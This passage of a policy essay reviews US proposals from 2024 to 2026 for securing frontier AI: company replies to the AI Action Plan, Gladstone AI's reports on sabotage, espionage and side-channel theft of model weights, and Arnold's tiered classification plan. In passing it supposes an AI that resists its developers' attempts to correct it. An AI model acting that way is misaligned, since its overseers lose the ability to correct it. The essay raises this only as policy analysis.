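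OpenAI was more willing to accept requirements for data centres abroad. It suggested that those in allied countries might have to meet standards for "model weight security" and staff vetting, and do without Chinese equipment. These would be compulsory security rules, which belong to the third step of the scale. Foreign operators would bear much of the cost, and a data centre in a friendly country might well be easier to infiltrate than one in Texas. But the thefts that American prosecutors had alleged by then, such as Linwei Ding's, took place inside companies in the United States.

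### Faster permits in exchange for security

The Institute for Progress (2025), a think tank in Washington, suggested getting companies to accept strict security by making it profitable rather than ordering them to. Like Aschenbrenner, it worried that a company that paid for such security when its rivals did not would fall behind them. He expected a single project to solve this problem.

It proposed that the government set up "Special Compute Zones", where companies could quickly build clusters drawing at least 5 gigawatts. Anthropic expected a single frontier training run to need about that much power by 2027. The government would speed up permits, help finance new power plants and use the Defense Production Act to give the zones priority for scarce equipment such as transformers. In return, companies would have to meet existing military and federal security standards. Because those standards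 were not written for AI, the government would also help with screening staff, monitoring, checking suppliers and testing defences.

Whether a company accepts the offer depends on how much time the zone would save it. If strict security slowed its research by 10%, it would lose 2.4 months over two years. Most companies would probably accept that if the zone brought their new cluster into use a year earlier. If the zone saved only a month, they would build elsewhere and avoid the rules. The offer looked attractive in 2025 because companies urgently needed electricity. Anthropic wanted the country to add 50 gigawatts for AI by 2027, and OpenAI complained that transmission lines could take ten years or more to build.

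The arrangement would mainly protect the weights, because it covers the buildings where companies train and run models. Researchers could still work in an office in San Francisco, and the valuable methods they know would be as exposed as before. Screening the people who use a cluster would help a little.

The Institute for Progress also wanted the Department of Defense to "build and operate a pilot SL-4 AI cluster", where engineers could work out how to secure so much hardware without making it unbearably slow. It said that no AI training data centre had yet reached SL4, but that one could within a few years. The cluster would also be used to develop AI for national security. The government would run this pilot, but the proposal would not have stopped companies from building their own models elsewhere.

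The institute did suggest using secrecy law as one way to speed up permits. It listed a provision in the environmental rules for projects that involve classified information, which can let agencies withhold parts of an environmental review from the public. People living near a new data centre might then learn less about its effects, even though the AI models it ran would still be on sale.

The Institute for Progress proposed easier visas for foreign researchers and a programme to recruit them, "modeled on Project Paperclip". Through Paperclip, the United States brought more than a thousand German scientists and engineers into its military research after the Second World War. The government can evidently admit foreigners to sensitive work when it wants their knowledge badly enough. But Paperclip also overlooked the Nazi records of some recruits, so it is a poor precedent for careful vetting.

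### Open models and exports

Classifying weights would make it illegal to publish them, and several of the replies favored publishing them. In OpenAI's reply, Lehane called choosing between open and closed models "a false choice" and wrote that "we need both". OpenAI hoped that developers in other countries would build on American open models rather than Chinese ones. It wanted export controls on weights, "if any", to balance this goal against protecting American property.

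Anthropic disagreed and asked for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights". At the time, the Biden administration's rule requiring licences to export the most advanced closed weights had not yet been rescinded. An export restriction limits the countries to which a company may send its weights, but doesn't limit which of its American staff may see them. On the scale, it belongs with the compulsory security rules, well short of classification. Google thought the Biden rule put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies, and took no position on open-weight models.

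The Institute for Progress wanted to secure models that would give an attacker a large advantage in fields such as hacking and biology, and to support open release of the rest with prizes and free computing. Sorting models by ability is reasonable but difficult to apply, because a model's abilities may become apparent only after its release, and nobody can recall a file people have already downloaded. The government would need good tests before release, so the institute wanted a team of federal specialists with access to companies' unreleased weights and research.

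### Where the requests fall on the scale

The table shows where the main requests fall on the five-step scale. Step 1 is advice, step 2 is clearances and secret briefings, step 3 is compulsory security rules, step 4 is classification, and step 5 is a state-run project.

| Reply | Main requests on secrecy and security | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Lehane, for OpenAI | Classified threat warnings, faster facility clearances, voluntary tests; custom models for secret government work | 1, 2; 4 for the custom models only |
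| Anthropic | Secret and open warning channels, faster staff clearances, NIST standards; export limits on some weights, compulsory tests if the evidence calls for them | 1, 2, some 3 |
| Google | More threat sharing, joint security research, voluntary tests | 1 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Voluntary tests, information sharing | 1 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | SL4 and SL5 standards, classified briefings, status as critical infrastructure | 1, 2 |
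| Institute for Progress | Security duties in return for federal help, a pilot military cluster | 3 for companies that accept |

Other institutes also answered the request without making secrecy their main concern. Just Security, a website on law and security policy, compared replies from OpenAI, Google, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Center for a New American Security and others, and said they offered ideas for advancing American leadership "without stifling innovation". In *Securing American AI Leadership*, the Federation of American Scientists called for "bold and targeted policies" building on the first Trump administration's work. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, expected even greater advances in AI during Trump's second term and called for "thoughtful policymaking".

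The Foundation for American Innovation published Samuel Hammond's plan for a Manhattan Project in 2023. Two years later, its *Developing an AI Action Plan* credited American dominance in AI to "the strength and dynamism of our private sector", but treated the security risks of AGI as unlike any others. Someone may well have asked the government, in one of the 10,068 archived replies, to classify AI research or take over the companies, but any such request had no visible influence on the plan.

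### The policy the companies inherited

Much of what the companies requested was already government policy. President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 told agencies to share threat information with AI developers and ordered a review of intelligence priorities so that agencies would pay more attention to foreign spying on the AI industry. It named the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, as the companies' main contact for voluntary tests of models before and after release. It also directed the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and the Department of Energy to develop classified tests for nuclear risks.

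The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asked for classified cyber tests from the same agency and classified nuclear tests from the Department of Energy's weapons branch. It was largely asking Trump to keep what Biden had begun. Trump had revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office, so nobody could be sure which programmes would survive. Anthropic encouraged the White House to preserve the AI Safety Institute and to use the memorandum's directives on buying AI for national security.

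The memorandum did not classify companies' models or methods. Its classified annex dealt with subjects such as countering adversaries' use of AI, so the public text is not a complete record of the policy. But a secret annex would have been a poor way to impose secrecy on private companies, which would have needed to know the rules to obey them.

### What the White House adopted

The White House responded on 23 July 2025 with *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). None of its more than 90 recommended actions would have classified frontier models or merged the companies into a state project.

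The White House told the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's testing centre and the intelligence agencies to work with leading developers to protect American AI from hackers, disloyal insiders and other threats. The plan set no security level for companies to reach and no penalty for ignoring the advice. Its recommendations on laboratory security did not include faster clearances, which OpenAI and Anthropic had both requested. In June, some members of Congress had proposed the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would have had the National Security Agency write a security guide for AI developers. The guide would also have been advisory.

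The White House was more ambitious about the government's own data centres, calling for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states, and for wider use of classified computing. These standards were meant for military and intelligence work, so they would not have protected the commercial data centres where companies train their models and keep their main copies.

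This matters because a thief needs only one copy. Suppose the chance of theft is 20% at the company that made a model and 5% at a government data centre that runs a second copy. If the risks are independent, the chance that someone steals at least one copy is 1 − 0.8 × 0.95, or 24%. Making the government's copy perfectly safe would reduce this only to 20%, while halving the company's risk would reduce it to 14.5%. The strict standards would therefore do little to prevent foreign theft of a commercial frontier model, though they would still protect the government's own data, which was their main purpose, and companies might learn from them.

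The companies got most of what they wanted on testing. The administration had renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, and the plan put it in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks with their developers. The plan did not make these tests compulsory, and the government revisited that question in a 2026 executive order.

The plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center under the Department of Homeland Security. Anthropic had named such centres, which already existed for other industries, as the model for the channel it wanted between the laboratories and the intelligence agencies. The new centre, however, was to serve critical infrastructure in general. It could warn a power company about attacks on the AI the company used, but it would not tell Anthropic who was trying to bribe its engineers. The plan also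 did not make AI a critical infrastructure sector of its own.

The White House supported open-weight models in the 2025 AI Action Plan, which says, "We need to ensure America has leading open models founded on American values." The plan gives three practical reasons: start-ups can use such models without depending on one supplier, businesses and agencies can run them on data too sensitive to send to an outside company, and academics need the weights for rigorous experiments. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models. Two weeks after the plan came out, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019.

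This policy would be hard to reconcile with a general rule that advanced AI is "born secret". A government can still encourage some companies to publish while helping others guard what they keep private, and the plan did both. The plan did not specify when a model becomes too dangerous to publish, the question the Institute for Progress had tried to answer.

Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan and said many of its recommendations reflected the company's March response. Anthropic still wanted strict export controls and a transparency standard for AI development. The plan promised better enforcement of chip controls but proposed no replacement for Biden's rule on exporting model weights.

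The plan also only made recommendations. *AI in every home*, an analysis by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, points out that the three executive orders Trump issued alongside the plan do bind federal agencies. The orders dealt with political bias in the government's AI, exports of American AI and faster permits for data centres, and none required AI companies to improve their security.

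Trump's order on permits was directly relevant to the exchange that the Institute for Progress had proposed. It revoked a January 2025 order in which Biden had offered federal land for AI data centres to companies that met certain conditions, including security measures. Large data centre projects could now get faster permits and access to federal land based mainly on their size and cost, without first committing to protect the models inside from foreign spies.

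## Gladstone AI's two reports, 2024 and 2025

While the White House was still writing its AI Action Plan, a small consultancy called Gladstone AI published a study of how the government might build superintelligence under tight security. Two brothers, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, run the firm, which briefs American officials on AI. They founded it with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official. A year earlier, the three had written a different plan for the State Department, under which the government would have licensed AI companies, limited the size of their models and perhaps jailed people for publishing model weights.

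### An action plan for the State Department

The Harrises began briefing government staff in 2021. They say many officials agreed the risks were serious but thought another office should deal with them. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, they eventually found a State Department bureau that handles nuclear, chemical and biological risks. The bureau wanted help deciding whether to monitor AI as well, and paid Gladstone, which had four staff, $250,000 for a report.

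After consulting more than 200 people over thirteen months, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), in *Defense in Depth*, urged the executive branch to impose temporary safeguards on AI developers. Congress would then create a Frontier AI Systems Administration, which could make rules and license companies, with criminal and civil liability behind it. TIME describes the most drastic measures:

- Congress would make it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. The new agency would choose the limit, for example just above what GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had needed.
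- Leading companies would need permission to train and release models above a second, lower threshold.
- The government would "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison for offenders.
- The agency could look into blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, though this might harm American industry and prove unworkable.

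The plan also included security requirements, because a foreign state could steal a model and turn it against the United States. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, explains in his long review, *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), that Gladstone AI expected these requirements to help American companies compete, since a lead is worth little if rivals can steal the weights.

A ban on publishing weights belongs with compulsory security rules, the third step on the scale, rather than with state secrecy, because a company could still sell access to the model and decide which employees saw the weights. Blocking efficiency research comes closer to classification, because an official would decide whether other scientists could read a private researcher's work.

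The idea follows from how Harris and colleagues measured safety. They used "breakout time", the time someone would need to train a system from scratch that matched the best existing one. Their example rules aimed for 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions. But a limit on computing power weakens as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, the rate that RAND's researchers later cited, a breakout time of 18 months falls to 9 months after eight months and to 4.5 after sixteen. The agency could keep lowering the limit or try to stop the better methods from spreading. A reader of Mowshowitz's review pointed out that a limit might even speed up the decline, because researchers who can't use more computing power will work harder on using less.

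### The reaction in 2024

The State Department did not answer TIME's requests for comment. Egan reported for CNN, in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, that a State Department official confirmed the agency had commissioned the report but stressed that the findings did not represent the government's views. A White House spokesperson pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI and urged Congress to pass bipartisan legislation. Neither TIME nor CNN quoted a response from the leading AI companies.

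Greg Allen, an AI policy specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the limit on training. Existing policy used computing thresholds to trigger reporting requirements, and he expected that to continue unless there was a shock. He sympathized with the worry about open models but asked whether a ban would move their developers to Europe.

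Open-source advocates were harsher. According to DailyAI, William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, compared the ban to *Fahrenheit 451*, the novel in which firemen burn books. He thought closed AI was more likely to cause a catastrophe. Edouard Harris told TIME that open source was "overall massively positive for the world" and that his team had spent a lot of time looking for an alternative to the ban. They supported it because anyone with a model's weights can cheaply strip out its safeguards, and because nobody can take back a published file.

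Critics also questioned the evidence. David Bader, who directs a data science institute in New Jersey, found "a lot of hype" alongside real threats, according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024). Gladstone had asked staff at leading laboratories to estimate the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024, and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Gladstone itself described these estimates as informal and probably biased. No such incident occurred that year, but even the highest estimate implied an 80% chance of that outcome.

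Mowshowitz agreed with most of Gladstone's picture but thought it would not convince an informed sceptic, and he found the computing thresholds too strict. One of the plan's authors replied that the numbers were "solely examples and not actual recommendations", since any fixed figure would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but said readers would treat an example as a proposal anyway, so he advised writers to choose examples they would be willing to adopt.

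### The Commerce Department's answer on open weights

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, advised against an immediate ban on publishing the weights of powerful models. NTIA's *Recommendations* concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future. The agency focused on marginal risk, meaning the harm that published weights make possible beyond what people could already do with closed models and other tools.

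NTIA wanted the government to choose warning signs for each danger, set a threshold for each sign in advance, and consider acting once a model reached one. The government might then let the public use the model only on its developer's computers, or forbid its release altogether. NTIA named export law and new legislation as possible legal grounds for these restrictions but did not examine them in detail.

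Gladstone and NTIA agreed that harm from published weights is hard to undo. Gladstone concluded that the government should leave a wide margin of safety. NTIA argued, in effect, that a ban on publishing weights would prevent researchers from collecting the evidence needed to tell whether the ban was justified.

Waiting is safe only if the government can react in time. NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the period between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that this period averaged about four months. In that time, officials would have to notice a dangerous ability, agree on a restriction and put it into force, and NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks. Test results might also mislead officials. According to The Decoder's *Ban on open source AI models*, Gladstone had warned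 that developers who know the questions can tune a model to pass. Secret government tests would reduce that problem, but they would not make American law apply to Chinese developers. NTIA acknowledged that the success of any restrictions would depend heavily on other countries adopting them too.

### Touring data centres with special forces

Gladstone's second report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, was much closer to Aschenbrenner's project than to Gladstone's earlier licensing plan. Harris and Harris (2025) cited Aschenbrenner's essays and the congressional commission's recommendation as signs that Washington might suddenly want such a project, and they set out to find what would go wrong with it.

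The Harrises spent twelve months on the work and interviewed more than 100 people, including intelligence officers, AI researchers, constitutional lawyers and data centre builders. They also toured data centres with former special forces soldiers and asked them to think like attackers. In the public version, they replaced sensitive passages with rows of asterisks and randomized the length of the rows so that nobody could guess the missing words.

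Nearly all the reports' sources are anonymous. This is reasonable for people describing how to sabotage a building, but it means readers can't check the most alarming claims, although they can check the figures on chip supply against public documents.

One such claim is that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre. A former special forces soldier supplied the cost figure, and the site's head of security estimated that repairs would take six months to a year. The report redacts the weapon and the target. The repair time is believable, because some electrical equipment has a waiting list of several years. The Harrises thought a few hundred thousand dollars of extra protection would fix the weakness.

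Gladstone also connected sabotage with theft, a connection that RAND's security levels for model weights do not make. If an attacker destroys a well-guarded data centre during an AI race, its owner must either stop work or continue somewhere less secure, where the weights are easier to steal. A project would therefore have to protect its buildings from sabotage to keep its secrets.

### Chips, controllers and stray signals

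Harris and Harris argued that many parts of an American data centre are already vulnerable to China. Most transformer substations contain Chinese parts. Servers also contain a small chip called a baseboard management controller, which monitors temperature and power and keeps running when the server is off. It can read the software that connects the hardware to the operating system, so an attacker who controls it gains access at a level below the usual defences. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of these controllers. The Harrises expected China to target the company but offered no evidence that China had succeeded.

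A former intelligence official told Gladstone that the only guaranteed defence was to control the whole supply chain, from the mine to the finished data centre. This fits badly with Gladstone's timetable, because it wanted the government ready to start building a secure site within months, and moving production to the United States would take years. Gladstone conceded that new chip factories might not matter if superintelligence arrived within about two years, since the country probably had enough chips already. But it distrusts the origins of those existing chips and controllers, and most of its suggestions for using suspect parts safely are redacted.

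Another danger is that an eavesdropper can sometimes work out what a computer is doing from its radio emissions, sound or vibration. Spies and engineers use the name TEMPEST for both these attacks and the defences against them. Security researchers have generally assumed that such attacks are too slow for stealing weights. If a model's file is one terabyte and its hardware leaks 1,000 bits a second, copying the file would take about 250 years. But a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about a quarter of a second, and a thief could use it to decrypt a copy of the file obtained some other way.

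The Harrises thought it "plausible" that some states could now steal weights directly through such signals. An attacker would need to collect about three million bits a second to take that file in a month. The evidence the Harrises could share was a demonstration in which hackers worked out the structure of a small model from its power consumption. A model's structure contains a tiny fraction of the information in its weights, so the demonstration falls far short of supporting the claim. The redacted lines before this passage may contain their main reasons.

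The defences include metal shielding, fibre-optic cables in place of copper, and empty space between the servers and the walls. Builders can't easily add these to a finished building, so the Harrises wanted a new data centre far from any city. They also wanted researchers to work in secure buildings away from towns, because a spy with a laser microphone could overhear them discussing a valuable method.

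### "Almost certainly" penetrated

In their summary, the Harrises state as fact that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every US frontier laboratory. About thirty pages later, they attribute a similar assessment to one unnamed former defence official with long experience of counterintelligence. They add that the government should assume China knows all the laboratories' algorithmic secrets.

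The claim that China has all the secrets needs far more evidence than the claim that the laboratories are penetrated, because one informant would rarely know everything. A laboratory is penetrated if a single employee reports to a foreign service. If a laboratory has 2,000 employees, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being an informant, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The chance that four such laboratories all have one is about 56%. Slightly more pessimistic assumptions would justify saying that all four are "almost certainly" penetrated. Someone designing defences could sensibly assume, as a precaution, that China has all the secrets, but this is not a finding. At least one later proposal for classifying AI relies on the report.

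The Harrises had some more specific evidence. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two security flaws that together would have let someone steal the company's most valuable model weights. He said managers had left the flaws open for months, and he didn't know whether anyone had since fixed them. A former intelligence official said that unpublished Google research had circulated among university students in China. Both accounts are serious if true, but the first describes only an opportunity for theft, and the second concerns only one company.

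They believed that most executives underestimated foreign spies, but they also quoted another former OpenAI researcher who disagreed. He thought the company's leaders understood the danger well enough and expected the government, at most, to "slap them on the wrist", though he stressed that this was a guess. If he is right, more warnings will achieve little, and companies will improve their security only when they face penalties.

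Some of the Harrises' evidence suggests that stopping theft would not secure a long lead. They called Chinese laboratories real contenders "even absent espionage". They also credited DeepSeek with three simple techniques that together made training more than ten times as efficient, and DeepSeek published those techniques. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that America has no lead until it secures its laboratories.

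### Researchers who could not get a clearance

A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of researchers at frontier laboratories were born abroad and that many were Chinese citizens, though he gave no figure for the latter. Since clearances normally go only to US citizens, a project that followed the ordinary rules could lose much of the staff it needed.

The Harrises described how Chinese intelligence pressures people through relatives in China, who may lose jobs, medical care or permission to travel. Intelligence officers told them that Chinese intelligence also targets American citizens of Chinese descent. In their most vivid example, Chinese students supposedly panicked after a power cut at a Berkeley dormitory because they could not make a compulsory check-in. The story passed from a student adviser to counterintelligence staff and then to a former official, who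 told the Harrises. It is weak evidence about students, and weaker still about AI researchers.

Gladstone wanted project staff to face detailed questions about family and travel, constant monitoring, and inspections of their personal phones and laptops. It also considered the existing Top Secret clearance process too slow and too limited, since investigators may overlook foreign-language sources, phone records and even a criminal record in another county. Private companies would run faster, broader checks, and an executive order would make the results count for access to the project. The order would also let laboratories hire and dismiss people based on these checks. This may be legal, because federal employment law already allows employers to reject people who fail a national security requirement set by executive order. Treating American citizens differently because of their ancestry would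 be much harder to defend under the Constitution.

The Harrises proposed expanding the Limited Access Authorization, which national laboratories use to bring in foreign specialists. Much would have to change, judging by the rules for defence contractors, which reserve the authorization for rare cases, cap it at the Secret level, and allow access only to information that the government could release to the person's own country. A Canadian researcher might qualify under such rules, but a Chinese one almost certainly would not.

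Better background checks would still exclude many innocent people. Suppose 1,000 researchers have close ties to China and five of them are informants. A check that catches 80% of informants and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else would remove four informants and about 100 loyal researchers, and leave one informant in place. The Harrises acknowledged that the project would lose talent because of security and that Chinese researchers had been "invaluable" to American technology. They did not estimate how many researchers the project could lose before it fell behind. They suspected that many of the best would accept surveillance and a remote site because they regard the work as a calling. That seems likely for some, but those who fail the check would be excluded even if they were willing to accept these conditions.

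### A public-private project

The Harrises concluded that the Department of Energy would probably have to oversee the project, with help from the intelligence agencies and the military. The department has experience with supercomputers, secure sites and nuclear non-proliferation. But most of the specialists they consulted, including some in the government, doubted that officials could run frontier research day to day. The companies would therefore do the research, while the department oversaw security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

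In December 2024 the department's own staff had questioned a practical part of the plan, telling the Harrises that nobody could bring together more than one gigawatt of power at a single site within a couple of years. The Harrises replied that gas turbine installers had confirmed that three to five gigawatts were possible, and guessed that the officials had considered only low-carbon sources.

The Harrises thought a national project would cost considerably more per year than the about $300 billion that large cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025. They doubted that Congress would pay for it without a frightening demonstration first. Private investors would therefore finance the research and earn returns from any model that the project could sell securely, while the government paid for security, control and oversight.

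This arrangement would give investors a reason to press for early sales, since they would lose money while the project decided whether a model was safe to sell. Customers could also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. The Harrises blamed commercial pressure for poor security at the laboratories, but their funding plan would bring some of that pressure into the project.

The Harrises based their proposed chain of command partly on the one for nuclear weapons. Several leaders would approve major decisions, and an official responsible for AI control would report directly to the head of the project. Whistleblowers would have legal protection, and overseers would speak to researchers without going through their managers. The Harrises admitted that strict security would keep the group in charge small, which makes abuse of power easier. They wanted as much transparency as possible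 but did not explain how the public could judge a project whose main decisions were secret.

Everyone the Harrises spoke to agreed that the project could not hide its energy use, so they expected China to notice it and try to disrupt it. They wanted the project to have an offensive counterintelligence team that would act against spies and interfere with Chinese AI projects from the first day. They answered the objection that this could lead to war by arguing that a private company approaching superintelligence would provoke sabotage anyway. The risk of sabotage is a good reason to defend the companies, but it doesn't show that attacking Chinese projects would make the United States safer. China would have more reason to retaliate if the American government was already sabotaging its data centres.

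The Harrises wanted an "offramp" through which the project's inventions would eventually reach businesses and the public. They listed how to build it as one of the questions for the project's designers, and did not say who would decide when to release a secret capability.

They also recommended steps the government could take without starting a project. It could regularly warn laboratories about foreign threats, declassify useful information faster and have the National Security Agency test the laboratories' defences. A month earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for better access to secret warnings.

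## Proposals for a classification system made for AI, 2025

Jason Ross Arnold's *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) used the Harrises' findings to argue for a new classification system that would treat the most dangerous AI models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. It appeared four months after the Harrises published their plan for a guarded project. Arnold teaches political science at Virginia Commonwealth University and has written books on open-government laws and on whistleblowers. He was an unlikely advocate for such a system, since he says he has "written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy".

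He needed a new system because neither ordinary classification nor Restricted Data covers methods that a company invents with its own money.

### Arnold's three tiers

Arnold's article appeared on the defence website War on the Rocks on 6 August 2025, two weeks after the White House released its AI Action Plan. He objected to the plan's light touch and thought that asking companies to defend themselves against a determined state was "a recipe for failure". He proposed sorting models by risk:

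- **Low risk.** The government would leave these models alone, apart from a little public disclosure, perhaps enough for outside groups to keep an eye on them.
- **Intermediate risk.** Developers would have to disclose information and evaluate their models' safety. At the same time, the state would enforce secrecy for especially sensitive assets, such as model weights and new algorithms and architectures.
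- **High risk.** Developers would work in secure data centres that the government audits. The models and the methods to build them would be state secrets. Staff would need federal vetting and a clearance, continuous security training and a programme for spotting disloyal colleagues.

Arnold names four factors for deciding a model's tier: autonomous decision-making, strategic planning, "goal preservation under adversarial conditions" and dual-use potential (usefulness for both peaceful and harmful purposes). He gives no measurements for any of them. The White House would convene a task force to set the boundaries between tiers. Its members would be laboratory executives, independent computer scientists and security officials from the intelligence agencies, the Departments of Defense and Energy, and the government's cybersecurity agency. The list includes no civil liberties lawyers or declassification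 specialists, which is surprising because Arnold is a critic of secrecy.

The top tier is clearly classification, the fourth step on the scale. The middle tier is harder to place because "state-enforced secrecy" could mean that a company must guard its weights to a set standard, which is a compulsory security rule, or that anyone who discloses them commits a crime. Either way, a developer could no longer publish the weights of a middle-tier model, although the White House had just encouraged American companies to do so.

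Arnold doubted that the country needed a full Manhattan Project. Under his proposal, AI companies would stay privately owned, and the government would share their security costs as a "strategic co-investment". He did not explain whether a company could still sell access to a model that was a state secret. If it couldn't, the lost sales would cost it far more than guards and audits, and it would have a strong reason to keep its models out of the top tier.

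### One model in three tiers

Suppose a company trains a model to write software. The model can work for eight hours without supervision. It plans a programming project well but does worse than experienced managers in a business simulation. Testers who try to argue it out of its instructions usually succeed. It also finds security flaws that skilled human hackers have missed.

The model's eight hours of unsupervised work would count as a high level of autonomy if the limit were one working day, but not if it were one week. Any fixed limit would also soon be out of date, as Gladstone's computing thresholds would have been, because more ordinary products would cross it as they improved.

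Goal preservation is the most confusing of the four factors. Arnold was presumably thinking of an AI that resists its developers' attempts to correct it. But a banking assistant that refuses to give a thief a customer's details is also preserving its goals under adversarial conditions, and its developers want it to. The task force would have to specify the adversary before it could tell whether a high score was good or bad.

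The model's ability to find security flaws is dual-use, since defenders can use it to repair programs and attackers can use it to break into them. But nearly every capable general-purpose model is dual-use to some degree, so this factor can't separate the tiers unless someone decides how much harm is too much.

Suppose the task force settles all this and rates the model medium for autonomy, medium for planning, low for goal preservation and high for dual-use potential. It still needs a rule for combining the ratings:

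| Rule | Tier of the imagined model |
|---|---|
| The highest rating decides | High risk |
| The most common rating decides | Intermediate risk |
| The lowest rating decides | Low risk |

The same model could therefore be an ordinary product or a state secret. A short article needn't settle such details, and Arnold proposed a task force that could do so. But even with better thresholds, timing would be a problem. A company learns much of what a model can do by testing it after training. By then many employees without clearances know the methods, and the government would have to clear them or bar them from their own work. Classifying a project from the start would avoid this, but officials would have to predict what the model could do.

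A company may also use the same training recipe for a small model in the bottom tier and a large one in the top tier. If the recipe is a state secret, the people who build the small model need clearances too. This makes it hard to believe Arnold's assurance that the "vast majority of AI development" would stay unregulated.

### Would disclosure rules stop spies?

Arnold was partly answering Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had proposed a federal law requiring leading developers to disclose their safety tests and their plans for reducing risks. Arnold thought this a reasonable compromise given the politics of the moment. But a company can publish an honest account of its safety tests while one of its engineers works for a foreign intelligence service. Arnold argued that disclosure suits a drug company because the regulator mainly wants to know whether the product is safe.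 He compared AI laboratories to private nuclear facilities, where the regulator also has to worry about theft and sabotage.

Much of Arnold's evidence that the laboratories are vulnerable comes from Gladstone AI, including the cheap attack on a data centre and the danger from Chinese parts. He also repeats Marc Andreessen's "swiss cheese" remark without naming Andreessen. He adds a former FBI director's statement that the bureau was opening a new counterintelligence case related to China every 12 hours. That is about 730 cases a year, but the figure is not limited to AI and doesn't show how many laboratories had lost anything.

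Arnold is right that disclosure doesn't keep out spies, but that is a reason to add security rules to Amodei's law rather than reject it. Arnold's own middle tier combines disclosure with security rules. The question of whether the two can be combined safely had come up in Congress three months earlier, at a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI trade secrets on 7 May. According to the hearing record, *Protecting Our Edge* (2025), the chair, Darrell Issa, warned that forcing companies to disclose trade secrets in the name of transparency would give foreign adversaries an advantage.

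President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump had since revoked, would have required some companies to tell the government how they protected their model weights. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, expected foreign hackers to break into records of this kind and use them as "a target list". His warning also applies to Arnold's top tier, because government auditors would collect the same details about the most valuable sites in the country, and their files would need protection nearly as strong as the weights.

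Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the subcommittee that security and transparency need not conflict. She wanted companies to guard their models, algorithmic secrets and data. She thought the public most needed to know other things, such as safety test results, the goals that developers train models to pursue, and how companies use AI internally. When information falls into both categories, a company could report it to the government through secure channels, or let independent auditors work on its premises under confidentiality agreements. On-site audits partly answer Villasenor, because the sensitive files never leave the company.

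Toner's separation is imperfect because when a company publishes impressive test results for a new kind of model, rivals learn that the approach works, as they did with OpenAI's o1. But this does much less harm than losing the method itself, and selling the model would give rivals the same information anyway.

AI Futures' *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from April 2025, argues that secret development would increase both the risk of losing control of AI and the risk that a few people gain too much power. Under the top tier of Arnold's plan, for example, uncleared scientists could not check a dangerous model's training for mistakes. The plan also needs an end date for secrecy, a way to appeal classification decisions and protection for whistleblowers, but his article offers none of these.

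### What Congress discussed

None of the five witnesses at the May hearing asked for classification in their opening statements. When asked what the government should do, Toner first pointed to the voluntary programmes through which agencies shared warnings with AI companies and helped test their models. She wanted Congress to fund and expand these programmes. Representative Thomas Massie then asked whether cooperation should be compulsory, and she answered, "No, most likely not."

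Nicholas Andersen, a former cybersecurity official at the Department of Energy, complained that the United States did not require "minimum security baselines" for companies building the next generation of models. He supported stronger requirements for technology firms that receive federal money. Benjamin Jensen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, suggested treating AI companies as critical infrastructure, but warned that voluntary sharing with the government could become "voluntold". He also wanted American hackers to retaliate against those who steal companies' secrets, and intelligence agencies to declassify evidence that companies could use in court.

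Christopher Mohr, who heads a trade association for software and information companies, told the subcommittee that "legal rights are not the problem". American law already protects trade secrets, he said, but nobody can make the Chinese government respect them. Classification would not change that, since Chinese spies already face prison if the FBI catches them.

Classification would affect employees more. Massie asked whether the biggest risk was that a rival would hire them, and Villasenor replied that he hoped people would respect their confidentiality obligations but noted that there had been problems. Under Arnold's plan, an engineer who took a classified method to a new employer could face prosecution as well as a lawsuit. Toner suggested a milder remedy, a law making it easier for AI companies to vet and monitor their staff intensively. The companies would then run something like a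 clearance process themselves and would still decide whom to trust.

Hank Johnson, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, defended cooperation with foreign universities, warning that "groundbreaking inventions rarely emerge when knowledge is walled off". His point applies even more strongly to classified research. Johnson also wanted to require companies to meet minimum cybersecurity standards.

Arnold hoped Congress would pass the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which was much milder than his own plan. It called for a National Security Agency "playbook" covering weaknesses in highly sensitive AI systems, ways of detecting threats, digital and physical defences, and what to do when those defences fail. He called it "a critical first step" towards his framework, but thought the playbook would work only with help from the FBI's counterintelligence division, which is responsible for stopping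 spies inside the United States. The playbook would not make any company's research secret, though Congress could later turn its advice into requirements.

### A treaty to stop the research

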